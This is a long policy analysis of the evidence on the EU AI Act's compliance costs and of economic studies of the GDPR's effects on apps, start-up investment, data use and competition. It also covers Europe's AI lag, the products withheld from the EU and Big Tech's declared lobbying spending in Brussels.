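The samples are small. The 75% is consistent with 30 firms out of 40. The published shares on how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards are consistent with 15 respondents, or possibly 30, two in five of whom couldn't say. The officials' estimate that waiting for standards would save up to €204 million a year is therefore based on answers from nine firms, or at most 18.

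Cost ranked lower. In the small-firm panel, 12% named a lack of resources and 8% named bureaucracy or duplicate procedures. The gap was narrower in the consultation, where 29 companies named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to AI and 25 named the burden of adapting their internal procedures. Another 27 worried about future legislation, and reopening the Act would add to that worry for a while.

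Uncertainty also costs money. The small firms listed staff, lawyers and consultants, and technical changes as their main costs, ahead of certification and monitoring. The 2021 cost study left out lawyers' fees.

The complaints still point to different remedies. Lawmakers would have to cut requirements that cost too much, but if firms are paying lawyers to explain the requirements, the authorities can reduce that expense by explaining them better. When the Commission asked small firms what would help most, they chose templates and toolkits (33%), a contact point for free advice (27%) and staff training (23%). In the AI Pact survey, 72% wanted a single platform with all the guidance. A separate call for evidence drew 512 submissions, and according to the officials, respondents of all types wanted targeted changes and no major overhaul of the Act.

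This evidence is less clear support for delaying the law. The staff document reports that 52.5% of the AI Pact respondents named late standards as a problem, then uses the same figure as evidence that firms struggle with the timetable. But a firm that wants the standards sooner does not necessarily want the law postponed. Most businesses that commented on the high-risk rules in the call for evidence did ask for more time, with proposals ranging from a year without penalties to a postponement of up to 24 months. Almost all the campaign groups that responded opposed this because they thought it could discourage companies from investing in compliance.

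The Commission also held an online discussion in September 2025 with ten companies, a business association and two civil society groups. Some participants put the cost at €100,000 or more for each high-risk system. A few firms in the small-firm panel estimated their overall costs at €150 to €50,000. Firms at the bottom of that range probably don't make high-risk systems, so an average of these figures would mean very little.

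### Interviews with companies

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews held in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study. The German AI Association supported it and opened its networks to the researchers, which probably affected who took part. Kilian had co-written the association's study of standards earlier that year.

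The researchers chose a varied group of interviewees, including SAP, BMW, the online bank N26, small medical-software firms and civil society groups. Interviews can show what complaints exist and how the problems arise, but 15 are too few to show how common each one is.

Most interviewees supported the Act's aims, and SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. The companies complained about overlap, vague definitions and missing contact points, and some of their complaints were specific enough to check. N26 said that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by roughly 90% with the risk-management rules that German banks already follow, and named the articles it meant. Tiplu, already subject to the medical-device rules, would accept the AI requirements as additions to its existing inspection but feared having to hire separate auditors.

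The most useful testimony came from Empion, a human resources company that expects the high-risk rules could apply to it. Its head of research called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said that documentation had always been part of good engineering there. This is direct evidence that business-as-usual costs are a large share of compliance costs, and it comes from a firm that could have claimed hardship. But it is only one firm, and it may be better organised than its competitors, in which case it would benefit if they struggled.

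Interviews can also reveal behaviour that firms wouldn't admit on a Commission form. The themes Hacker and colleagues identified in their interviews include avoiding high-risk products and "calculated non-compliance", which means weighing the risk of a fine against the cost of obeying.

The German AI Association's study of standards, produced with the General Catalyst Institute, is based on interviews with only 23 AI providers. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site, summarises it. The providers reported that implementing a single standard takes six to 12 months. The standards bodies were then planning about 35. The study puts the yearly cost for small and medium-sized firms at about €200,000 or more, and recommends fewer standards, subsidies for small firms and at least 12 more months.

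The article names two interviewees, the defence company Helsing and the model developer Mistral. They are odd choices for a study of high-risk standards, because the Act exempts military AI and covers Mistral's models in a separate chapter, though both companies may have other products that the standards would cover. An association and an investor's institute that both want regulatory relief collected the estimate for "SMEs" from leading AI providers, so it is weak evidence about a 30-person firm that belongs to no association.

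### Larger samples

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys enterprises with ten or more staff every year, outside finance and a few other sectors. The 2025 survey covered reasons for not using AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains the results carefully. Of the firms that had considered AI, 70% gave a lack of expertise as a reason for not using it, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% worries about data protection. Only 18% said AI wasn't useful to them.

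Of all firms in scope, only 11.1% had considered AI and about 6% named legal uncertainty. A lobbyist can correctly cite either the 6% figure or the higher share among firms that had considered AI, depending on which suits the argument.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, gives the shares of all firms by size:

| Reason for not using AI | 50–249 staff | Over 250 staff |
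|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |

Legal uncertainty came ahead of cost in this survey too, which no company or trade association ran. Markeviciute also infers that most firms see AI as useful, because only about 2% called it useless. This doesn't follow, because most of the firms counted in that percentage had never considered AI and so had no reason to answer the question.

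The Eurostat question doesn't name the AI Act, so the uncertainty may concern the GDPR, copyright or liability. Most of these firms would be deployers, which have few duties under the Act unless their use is high-risk. The share that named legal uncertainty rose only from 52.5% in 2024 to 53.6% in 2025, although the Act's first duties began to apply in that time.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has surveyed far more businesses than any study of the Act itself. Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI*, from 2026, reports that the 17,000 European businesses surveyed spend 42% of their technology budgets on compliance, and that 38% of start-ups would consider leaving Europe to grow. The previous year's survey put compliance at about 40% of IT budgets and found that 68% of companies had difficulty interpreting the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European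 businesses, AWS report finds*.

The 42% can't be the cost of the AI Act, whose main duties haven't started. It covers compliance in general and may include security and record-keeping that firms would pay for anyway. AWS would also gain from lighter rules, and it sells tools that help customers comply with the existing ones.

The AWS survey had 17,000 respondents, so its random error is below one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct for bias. The survey found that 54% of European businesses use AI, while Eurostat's figure for 2025 was 20%. One year's growth can't explain most of that gap. The two surveys must have reached different kinds of firms or defined "use" differently, and either problem would also affect the AWS results on regulation.

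### How the answers go wrong

Firms choose whether to answer a consultation, and those with a complaint have more reason to. Self-selection can also make compliance look easier than it is, because AI Pact signatories volunteered to prepare early and may find the Act easier than others do. Firms that plan to ignore the Act are unlikely to respond.

Many respondents also don't know the law. Shortly after the Act entered into force, the German digital association Bitkom commissioned a survey of 602 companies. Silicon's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act* reports that 24% had never heard of the Act and 3% had studied it in depth. Awareness has surely improved since, but managers can still call a law burdensome in a survey without having read it. Even well-informed respondents were predicting the cost of high-risk duties that no authority had yet enforced.

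The wording of a survey question can determine the result. The Commission asked small firms what kind of support would most reduce the burden of the AI Act, which presupposes that the Act is a burden. Only 4% answered that they needed no support. Asking whether a start-up would "consider" moving abroad raises a similar problem, because a firm can consider moving without committing to it.

Respondents may also shape their answers to influence policy. The AI Pact survey ran while the Commission was openly collecting ideas for the Omnibus, so companies knew that a high estimate could help loosen the rules. Sponsors have reasons to prefer certain answers too. Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* reports an Austrian survey by the data company CRIF, the consultancy EY and Business Circle, in which 64% of companies that use AI had done little or nothing to prepare. CRIF's press release concluded that companies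 underestimate the Act and that gaps in their data hold AI back. The finding may be right, but CRIF sells data services and could gain customers from it.

### A better survey

Because the high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, researchers have time to conduct a proper baseline survey. They could draw firms at random from business registers, so that association membership does not affect selection, and add extra firms from recruitment, health and credit. They could then ask a few factual questions about each product to establish which firms are high-risk, rather than rely on the firms' own opinion.

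Affected firms could report the hours and invoices for each task in 2027 and again in 2029, along with what they would have done without the law. Comparing the two years would show the actual change, and auditors could check a sample of the invoices. Researchers would also need to trace firms that had dropped a product or closed, since a survey of firms still selling their products would miss them.

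A Dutch consultancy wrote *A Business-Centric Approach to Cutting Red Tape* (2025) for the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, at the request of the committee's Employers' Group. The study criticises the EU's reliance on forecasts and suggests following "indicator companies", typical firms in each sector whose burdens researchers would calculate under the rules of several member states. This is cheaper than a large survey and would show how burdens differ between countries. But the study also proposes a target, a 20% to 25% cut in each indicator company's burden, before anyone has measured the burden or asked what the rules achieve.

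None of these surveys included the people the Act is supposed to protect. A survey of job applicants or borrowers could show how often they notice a wrong decision and whether anyone explained it to them, which a survey of companies can't. It would have its own biases, and many applicants and borrowers wouldn't know that an AI system had assessed them.

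## Measured effects of earlier rules, and Europe's lag in AI

The AI Act's high-risk rules have not yet started to apply, so the closest precedent is the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Economists have studied the GDPR's effects on apps, start-up funding, cloud computing and websites, and critics of the AI Act often cite their results.

### How the studies work

Most of the studies compare European firms with a group the law didn't cover, usually American firms, and check whether the gap between the two groups changed after May 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps separate the law's effect from the many other changes in those years, which a before-and-after comparison of European firms alone can't do.

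Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical European firm and a typical American firm each stored 100 units of data before the law. Two years later the European firm stores 150 and the American one 200. The European firm stores 50% more than before, but 25% less than if it had kept pace with the American one. A researcher would report this as a 25% decrease. Many of the "falls" in this literature are of this kind, and newspaper summaries rarely mention it.

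The method assumes that without the GDPR, both groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did so before 2018, but not whether they would have continued to. If something else affected only one group at about the same time, the estimate will include its effect as well as the law's. Finding an unaffected group is also hard, because the law covers foreign firms that serve people in the EU.

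### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%. Since developers can't predict which apps will succeed, fewer launches also meant fewer successful apps. The paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

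They had no comparison group of unaffected apps, because almost any app might have European users, so they relied heavily on timing. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, offered another explanation for the lost apps the same month. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and it was clearing out old and low-quality apps for the first time in the store's ten years. By their account, the store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, another half a million by the end of April, and about 750,000 more between mid-May and October.

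Roughly 45% of the loss of apps came before the GDPR applied. Under Janßen and colleagues' theory, developers would drop weak apps only when the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop.

The reply is less convincing on new launches. Kollnig and Binns point to Google's stricter review and its new search algorithm, but launches also halved in Apple's store, where neither applied. The decline in Apple's store began in 2017, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was filling up.

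Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These developers were still in business, so their answers may understate the loss. Still, the answers suggest that the loss was real but much smaller than a third of all apps.

### Start-up money

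Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the study's publisher. The relative fall was about 31% for ventures that depend heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. It was largest in the first six months.

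A relative fall can overstate the loss. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap grows by two deals although only one moved. But the researchers found a similar effect when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so a shift to America probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

A follow-up study of 97,717 deals found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount they invested fell by 13%. European investors showed no statistically significant decline. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the effect weakened over time. Two of the researchers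 acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

In a later version of the study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jin, Leccese and colleagues add a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on personal data and those that don't. This helps to remove the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups, such as a weak economy. They report a 19.2% relative decline in the data-heavy European industries, but only for funding rounds that involved American investors and no Europeans. Some of those Americans may have switched to investing with European partners rather than leaving Europe, since the earlier version found that they increasingly joined such rounds.

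This result is probably the strongest evidence of harm in the literature, because it has held up under several research designs. But it concerns access to American money in particular, and the data end in 2019.

### Data storage and the 20% figure

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of a large cloud-computing provider to compare 37,304 firms that operated only in the EU or only in the US, matched by industry and earlier cloud use. One of the four researchers works at Microsoft Research. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms, relative to earlier trends.

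To estimate what this cost firms, the researchers modeled how firms combine data and computing. They estimated that firms behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. Storage is about a quarter of what these firms spend on storage and computing together, so that combined spending rises by 3.9%. Because it is a small part of what firms spend overall, total production costs rise by 0.62% for software firms, 0.16% for services and 0.08% for manufacturing. The increase totals €18.1 billion a year across the EU industries they studied.

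Public debate has mostly repeated the larger percentage. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has said that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms, which matches an earlier version of this study. Listeners could easily mistake this for a 20% increase in the cost of doing business, which would be more than 30 times the study's estimate for software firms.

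Even the 20% estimate may be wrong. In *Innovation and the GDPR* (February 2026), Martin and von Grafenstein object that the law regulates all processing of personal data, including computing, so a change in the ratio of storage to computing can't show what the law costs. They also note that cloud use fell most among manufacturers, which presumably handle less personal data than software companies do. They suggest investment in AI, which uses a lot of cloud capacity, as another cause. That investment more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe.

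Demirer and colleagues matched firms by industry and amount of cloud use, ran separate checks for price differences and for firms with several cloud providers, and found similar results each time. None of these checks would detect faster AI adoption by American firms in the same industry. Their estimate also leaves out any effect on innovation and any benefit to the people whose data firms hold.

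### Google and Facebook gain ground

Researchers can use websites to test whether a law with fixed costs favours large companies, because a visitor's browser connects to every outside company that a site uses for advertising, statistics or video. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded these connections on more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, appearing to the sites as a visitor from France.

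One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside vendors. They were more likely to keep large vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. Concentration rose just as much on sites that didn't ask visitors for consent, so the websites themselves were choosing the large vendors, perhaps because they thought a well-known supplier was legally safer.

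By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, websites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, and they trust their estimates for the first weeks most. They also point out that authorities fined nobody over these practices until the end of 2020. Vendor use may therefore have recovered because websites adapted to the law, or because they noticed that nobody was enforcing it.

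Research on visitor numbers partly supports the second explanation. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and reports that weekly visits were down 4.9% after three months and 10% after 18 months. The smallest sites lost the most, and losses grew with enforcement, though nearly a quarter of sites gained visits. Martin and von Grafenstein warn that this kind of data can exaggerate the decline, because visitors who refuse tracking may still visit the site without being counted.

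*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book from October 2026, reports a study by Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente in which the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales. Smaller firms again bore more of the burden. The book also explains that such findings are one-sided because the benefits of privacy don't appear in company accounts.

### Firms that gained

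A few studies found benefits. In *Regulation as opportunity*, Cao and Kretschmer (2026) studied large American lenders and payment companies. Those that did more business in Europe, and so had more to do under the GDPR, had larger increases in revenue and operating income and invested more in machine learning. Cao and Kretschmer suggest this is because companies need well-organised data for AI but put off the unpleasant work of organising it until the law forced them to do it.

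This is plausible, but Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the sample contained only 11 corporations, all American and very rich. These companies could use the reorganised data at home under looser American rules, which a European company, such as a bank in Lisbon, can't do.

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, found no clear gain or loss in innovation from the GDPR. Since the regulation applies to practically every German firm, they used a German innovation survey covering 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said that data protection had affected their innovation, for better or worse, with similar firms whose managers said it hadn't. Total innovation output didn't change significantly, but the share of sales from improvements to existing products rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the share from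 entirely new products fell by 0.9 points.

Blind and colleagues think the law made firms reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer resources for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms changed products only to make them compliant, then reported the changes as innovations. For example, a German company that adds a deletion button has changed its product, but its customers may not pay more for it.

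The law also created a market for compliance software. American companies now dominate it.

### The 2026 review

Martin and von Grafenstein originally planned to call their review "Much Ado about Little?" because they expected small effects, but they changed their minds. They reject the one-third figure for apps and the 20% figure for data costs, and they criticise a much-discussed study of clinical trials that did not account for Covid. They still conclude that, on balance, the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe.

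Their evidence includes the venture capital studies, the shift away from new products and surveys of German firms. In annual surveys by the digital association Bitkom, between 56% and 100% of responding companies have said each year since 2020 that the GDPR made innovation projects fail or kept them from starting, compared with 14% in 2019. A question that every company answers the same way probably doesn't measure much, and Bitkom campaigns for lighter rules. The research institute ZEW got milder answers in 2019, when 35% of firms said the law complicated innovation and 40% saw no effect.

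There is more testimony than data on how the GDPR has affected medical research. A Nordic research consortium reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper which found that the drug companies most exposed to the GDPR ran about 18% fewer mid-stage clinical trials. In Finland, however, a study of research using health registers found that a 2020 national law had harmed this research but the GDPR had not.

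The effects that studies have measured are mostly small, and few of the studies cover the years after 2021. Small yearly losses could add up, but nobody has measured whether they did.

Martin and von Grafenstein read the same studies but disagree about the remedy. Martin, a political scientist, doubts that some of the protection is worth its cost, and wants lawmakers to lower the substantive requirements and make it easier to collect and share data. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the law's text already allows most of what researchers and firms want to do, and that unclear guidance and a very cautious German compliance culture needlessly stop them from doing it.

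### What carries over to the AI Act

Some of the mechanisms are clearly the same, since both laws impose fixed costs, use open-ended wording and leave most enforcement to national authorities. Johnson and colleagues' explanation for the gains by Google and Facebook could also apply to high-risk AI. An employer worried about liability may prefer recruitment software from a well-known supplier even if a start-up's product is better.

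Venture capital deals in consumer-facing companies declined after lawmakers adopted the GDPR in 2016, but deals in companies that sell to other businesses declined only in 2018, when it began to apply. Many high-risk AI systems are sold to businesses, so if investors behave the same way again, the clearest reaction would come around December 2027 and may partly fade.

The laws differ most in how many firms they cover. The GDPR applies to more than 20 million firms, including any small manufacturer that keeps records on its staff. By the earlier estimates, only about 7,400 to 18,900 firms provide high-risk AI systems. Even if the GDPR figure of €18.1 billion a year is right, it can't be used to estimate the total cost of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The 2021 study's upper estimate for those rules was a twenty-fifth of that figure.

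The same caution applies to start-up funding. If a quarter of AI start-ups are high-risk, as in the German count, and deals for them fall by 31%, as they did for data-heavy ventures after the GDPR, deals for AI start-ups as a whole would fall by about 8%. That would still be a serious loss, all of it borne by the high-risk firms, but it's well below the 26% that people quote. The estimate also assumes that investors would react as strongly to a different law, which is a guess.

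The GDPR limits how firms may use personal data, which AI developers want in large amounts, while the AI Act mostly adds requirements for certain uses of finished systems. So evidence that data protection slows AI development isn't evidence that the AI Act does, and weakening the AI Act wouldn't remove the limits on personal data.

In Bitkom's surveys, the share of German firms saying that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI rose from 34% in 2022 and 2023 to 52% in 2024. ZEW's figure for the information economy rose from 13% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. Frey and Presidente also studied patents up to 2021, and Martin and von Grafenstein report that AI patenting by EU companies fell by 1.1% after 2018. European companies filed slightly more patents for AI methods that need little data and slightly fewer for those that need a lot. The 1.1% drop is a small part of the gap between Europe and the United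 States.

The AI Act's postponed dates could allow a better study than any of these. Stand-alone high-risk systems come under the rules eight months before AI in products such as medical devices. Researchers could compare the two groups of European firms during those months instead of comparing Europe with America. However, eight months is short, and the product makers will already be preparing to comply.

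### Why Europe trails the United States

Europe is a long way behind the United States and China in AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. It put US private investment in AI that year at $109 billion. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify and China about 15%, which left about a tenth for Europe and the rest of the world.

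Part of Europe's lag in AI predates the GDPR and the AI Act, the laws that companies blame for it, although either may have widened the gap. American investment in AI pulled ahead of Europe's between 2018 and 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The big American cloud companies were well established before the GDPR. Venture capital in general has averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU over the past decade, compared with 0.7% in the United States.

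Britain offers a rough comparison, since it has kept the GDPR's rules but has no AI Act. Private investment in AI there was $4.5 billion in 2024, about a third of the American level relative to the size of the economy, and the AI Act does not explain that gap.

American venture funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013, or very roughly $67 billion a year. The estimated loss of American investment because of the GDPR, $1.6 billion a year, is about 2% of that. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the GDPR may have done damage that doesn't show up in investment deals. But it would have to be many times more harmful than estimated to explain most of the difference.

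Other explanations are at least as well supported. Draghi's 2024 report describes several of them:

- European households save more than American ones (€1,390 billion against €840 billion in 2022), but little of the money reaches young companies.
- Close to 30% of the European start-ups that were founded between 2008 and 2021 and reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.
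- European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal to anyone building a data centre and very little to a firm that makes recruitment software.

The unfinished single market is another reason Europe lags in AI. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between European countries have the same effect as a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. Economists infer these figures from how much less countries trade with each other than within their own borders, so they include the effects of language and habit as well as red tape. An Italian may prefer an Italian accountant, for example, and changing the rules wouldn't alter that. But a start-up in Milan does face 27 sets of company, tax and employment law across the EU, while one in Texas faces far fewer differences between states.

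Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere, makes the best-known case against blaming digital regulation for Europe's lag. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, she blames the fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which cites her, goes further and calls the trade-off between innovation and regulation "largely illusory".

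The GDPR studies don't support that last step. Europe's other problems don't show that regulation is harmless, and the venture capital results in particular are hard to explain away. The economics newsletter Silicon Continent takes the opposite view from Bradford's, arguing that there is growing evidence that the GDPR does Europe's technology sector more harm than good. It cites a critical paragraph in Draghi's report. Draghi lists regulation as one of several causes, and some of the rules he complains about are national ones.

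The causes also affect each other. The GDPR seems to have put off American investors but not European ones, so it would probably have done less damage if Europe had deeper capital markets and its start-ups depended less on American money. Fragmentation also makes regulation more expensive when national authorities interpret the same text differently. But an EU regulation can replace 27 national laws, which was part of the case for both the GDPR and the AI Act. Repealing the AI Act might well leave start-ups having to comply with several national AI laws.

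### Products that arrive late

Europeans notice regulation most when an American company launches something everywhere except in the EU. The best-known recent cases involve Google, Meta and Apple.

| Product | Withheld | Law at issue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini | Spring 2023 | GDPR; the Irish regulator wanted more information | Launched in the EU in July 2023 |
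| Meta AI, an assistant | June 2024 | GDPR; training on Europeans' public posts | Launched in March 2025 with fewer features |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | July 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly the GDPR | The April 2025 licence still excluded EU-based companies |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Launched in the EU around the start of April 2025 |
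| Apple's iPhone Mirroring | June 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Still missing at the end of 2025 |

None of these companies mainly blamed the AI Act. The cases are evidence about data protection and competition law, though politicians often cite them when discussing "AI regulation". Three of the five products arrived within a year. A delay of a few months does users some harm, especially businesses competing with American ones that already use the tool, but it is very different from a ban.

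Apple said it held back Apple Intelligence in the EU because the Digital Markets Act's duty to open its systems to rivals' products would force it to compromise its users' privacy and security. The law probably did delay the iPhone version. Apple Intelligence came to Macs in the EU in October 2024, months before it came to iPhones, and the Act's duties cover the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. That doesn't show that the law made an iPhone launch impossible, since Apple later managed one. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the delay as an admission that the feature would shut out competitors.

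Large companies can also gain by withholding a product as a bargaining move. Suppose a six-month delay costs a company €50 million, and relaxing the law would be worth €1 billion to it. If the delay raises the chance of that by only ten percentage points, the expected gain is €100 million, so it makes sense to delay even if complying would be cheap. A start-up can almost never gain this way, because no lawmaker will notice that its product is missing. When a small firm stays out of Europe, compliance cost or legal uncertainty is therefore a more likely explanation.

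In September 2025 Apple asked the Commission to repeal the Digital Markets Act, listing delayed features among its reasons. One of them, live translation through its earphones, reached the EU that December with the Act still in force. Apple may have needed the extra months for engineering work, as it said, but it also had good reason to mention the delay while it was asking for the repeal.

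## Lobbying registers and campaigns on earlier technology laws

Withholding a product is an expensive way to put pressure on lawmakers, and most companies rely instead on ordinary lobbying through meetings, position papers, trade associations and paid advisers. Some of this lobbying leaves a public record that researchers can count. Leaks, court filings and freedom-of-information requests also reveal the companies' aims in a few campaigns.

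### What the register covers

Organisations that want to influence the EU institutions declare their budget, staff and interests in the Transparency Register. The register isn't legally binding, and the EU can't fine anyone for a false entry, but lobbyists must register to get a European Parliament badge. Under rules in force since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish those meetings. MEPs must publish theirs too, but can still meet lobbyists who aren't registered, as Kergueno explains in *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

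The new rules make it hard to compare years. Kergueno counted 27,523 Commission meetings between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the whole of the previous five-year term. More than 4,100 organisations joined the register in 2025, up from the usual few hundred a year. Kergueno attributes both increases largely to the rules, so the figures would have jumped even without more lobbying.

Organisations declare their own lobbying budgets, mostly by choosing a band such as €100,000 to €199,999. *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* (Kroet, 2024) reports that Amazon raised its declared spending for 2023 from €2.75 million to €5 million after campaign groups complained. The European Policy Centre's *EU ethics reform* notes that Google once declared 6.45 full-time lobbyists when the LinkedIn profiles of more than 20 of its staff suggested that lobbying was their job.

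Overstated spending in the register is a larger problem than omitted spending. In February 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported 28 suspicious entries. The register's staff had 17 corrected, removed seven and confirmed four, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) puts the changes at €47.7 million. Companies had left out only €2.45 million of that, and the other 95% was money that organisations had declared by mistake or that didn't belong in the register. The two groups chose which entries to report, so the results are weak evidence about the average entry, but they are a good reason to distrust any total calculated from unchecked entries.

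Other spending is outside the declared budgets or hard to connect to a company:

- Law firms and consultancies must declare what each client pays them for lobbying. But SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, found that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had an undisclosed network of law firms, consultants and think tanks at EU workshops on the Digital Markets Act.
- Think tanks declare their whole budget and main funders, but no lobbying budget. Four in Brussels, including CEPS, receive money from all five of the largest American technology companies, according to Marinescu (2025), in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. CEPS led the 2021 cost study and publicly corrected the €31 billion estimate that suited those companies, so a list of donors is poor evidence about any one paper.
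- National ministers vote on EU laws, so companies also lobby in national capitals. Meta's German subsidiary spent about €1.45 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the German Bundestag's lobby register's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) entry. That is about a seventh of what Meta declares in Brussels, though some of it will have concerned German law.

### Counting the digital industry

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the technology industry's lobbying register entries several times. Both groups campaign for stricter lobbying rules, but they use public data that anyone can check.

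| Published | Who is counted | Declared yearly budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The digital industry | €97 million |
| September 2023 | The digital industry, 651 organisations | €113 million |
| October 2025 | The digital industry, 733 organisations | €151 million |
| June 2026 | The 23 technology companies and associations that declare €1 million or more | €73 million |

The 2025 count includes every digital organisation in the register, while the 2026 count of €73 million includes only the largest, so the lower figure doesn't mean that spending halved. The difference between the two counts is roughly €78 million for about 710 smaller organisations, or about €110,000 each.

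The growth rate of lobbying is less clear. Total spending rose by 34% between 2023 and 2025, but sources differ on how many organisations were lobbying in 2023. The 2025 study, as Marinescu reports it, counted 565, which would mean that the number of organisations grew by 30% and the average budget rose from €200,000 to €206,000. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gave 651, which would mean that the average budget rose by about 19%. Some of the newcomers were AI companies that had just arrived in Brussels, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and others signed up because of the new rules.

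The largest companies are better evidence because they were in the register throughout. The ten biggest spenders increased their lobbying spending from €40 million to €49 million in two years (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). LobbyControl finds a 58% increase between 2020 and 2026, two years in which about the same number of technology organisations declared €1 million or more. Amazon accounts for more than a quarter of that increase, but it has under-declared before, so some of its increase may not be new spending.

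The 2025 study also counted 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 two years earlier and more than the number of MEPs. In the first half of 2025, large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs. The separate tallies for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft add up to 170 and 240, so some of them must have attended the same meetings. AI came up in 58 of the Commission meetings, far more often than any other subject. Parliament withdrew Amazon's access badges in February 2024 after the company refused to attend a hearing on its warehouses, but Amazon still had 49 meetings with MEPs in the first half of 2025.

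### Other industries and campaign groups

Technology has a slightly larger declared budget than any other industry in the 2026 count. Finance follows with €66.75 million, energy with €52 million, and chemicals and agriculture with €46.5 million. The chemical industry's association, CEFIC, has the largest single budget at €12.3 million, compared with about €10 million for Meta.

Eight months earlier, the same campaigners had described a much wider gap. The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* quotes them as saying that the ten largest digital spenders paid three times as much as the top ten in the pharmaceutical, financial and car industries. TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025) reported that they outspent the top ten in those industries combined. Comparing only the top ten makes an industry's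 spending look relatively larger if it is concentrated in a few companies. Finance has 37 organisations spending above €1 million and technology has 23, so much of the financial industry's spending falls outside its top ten.

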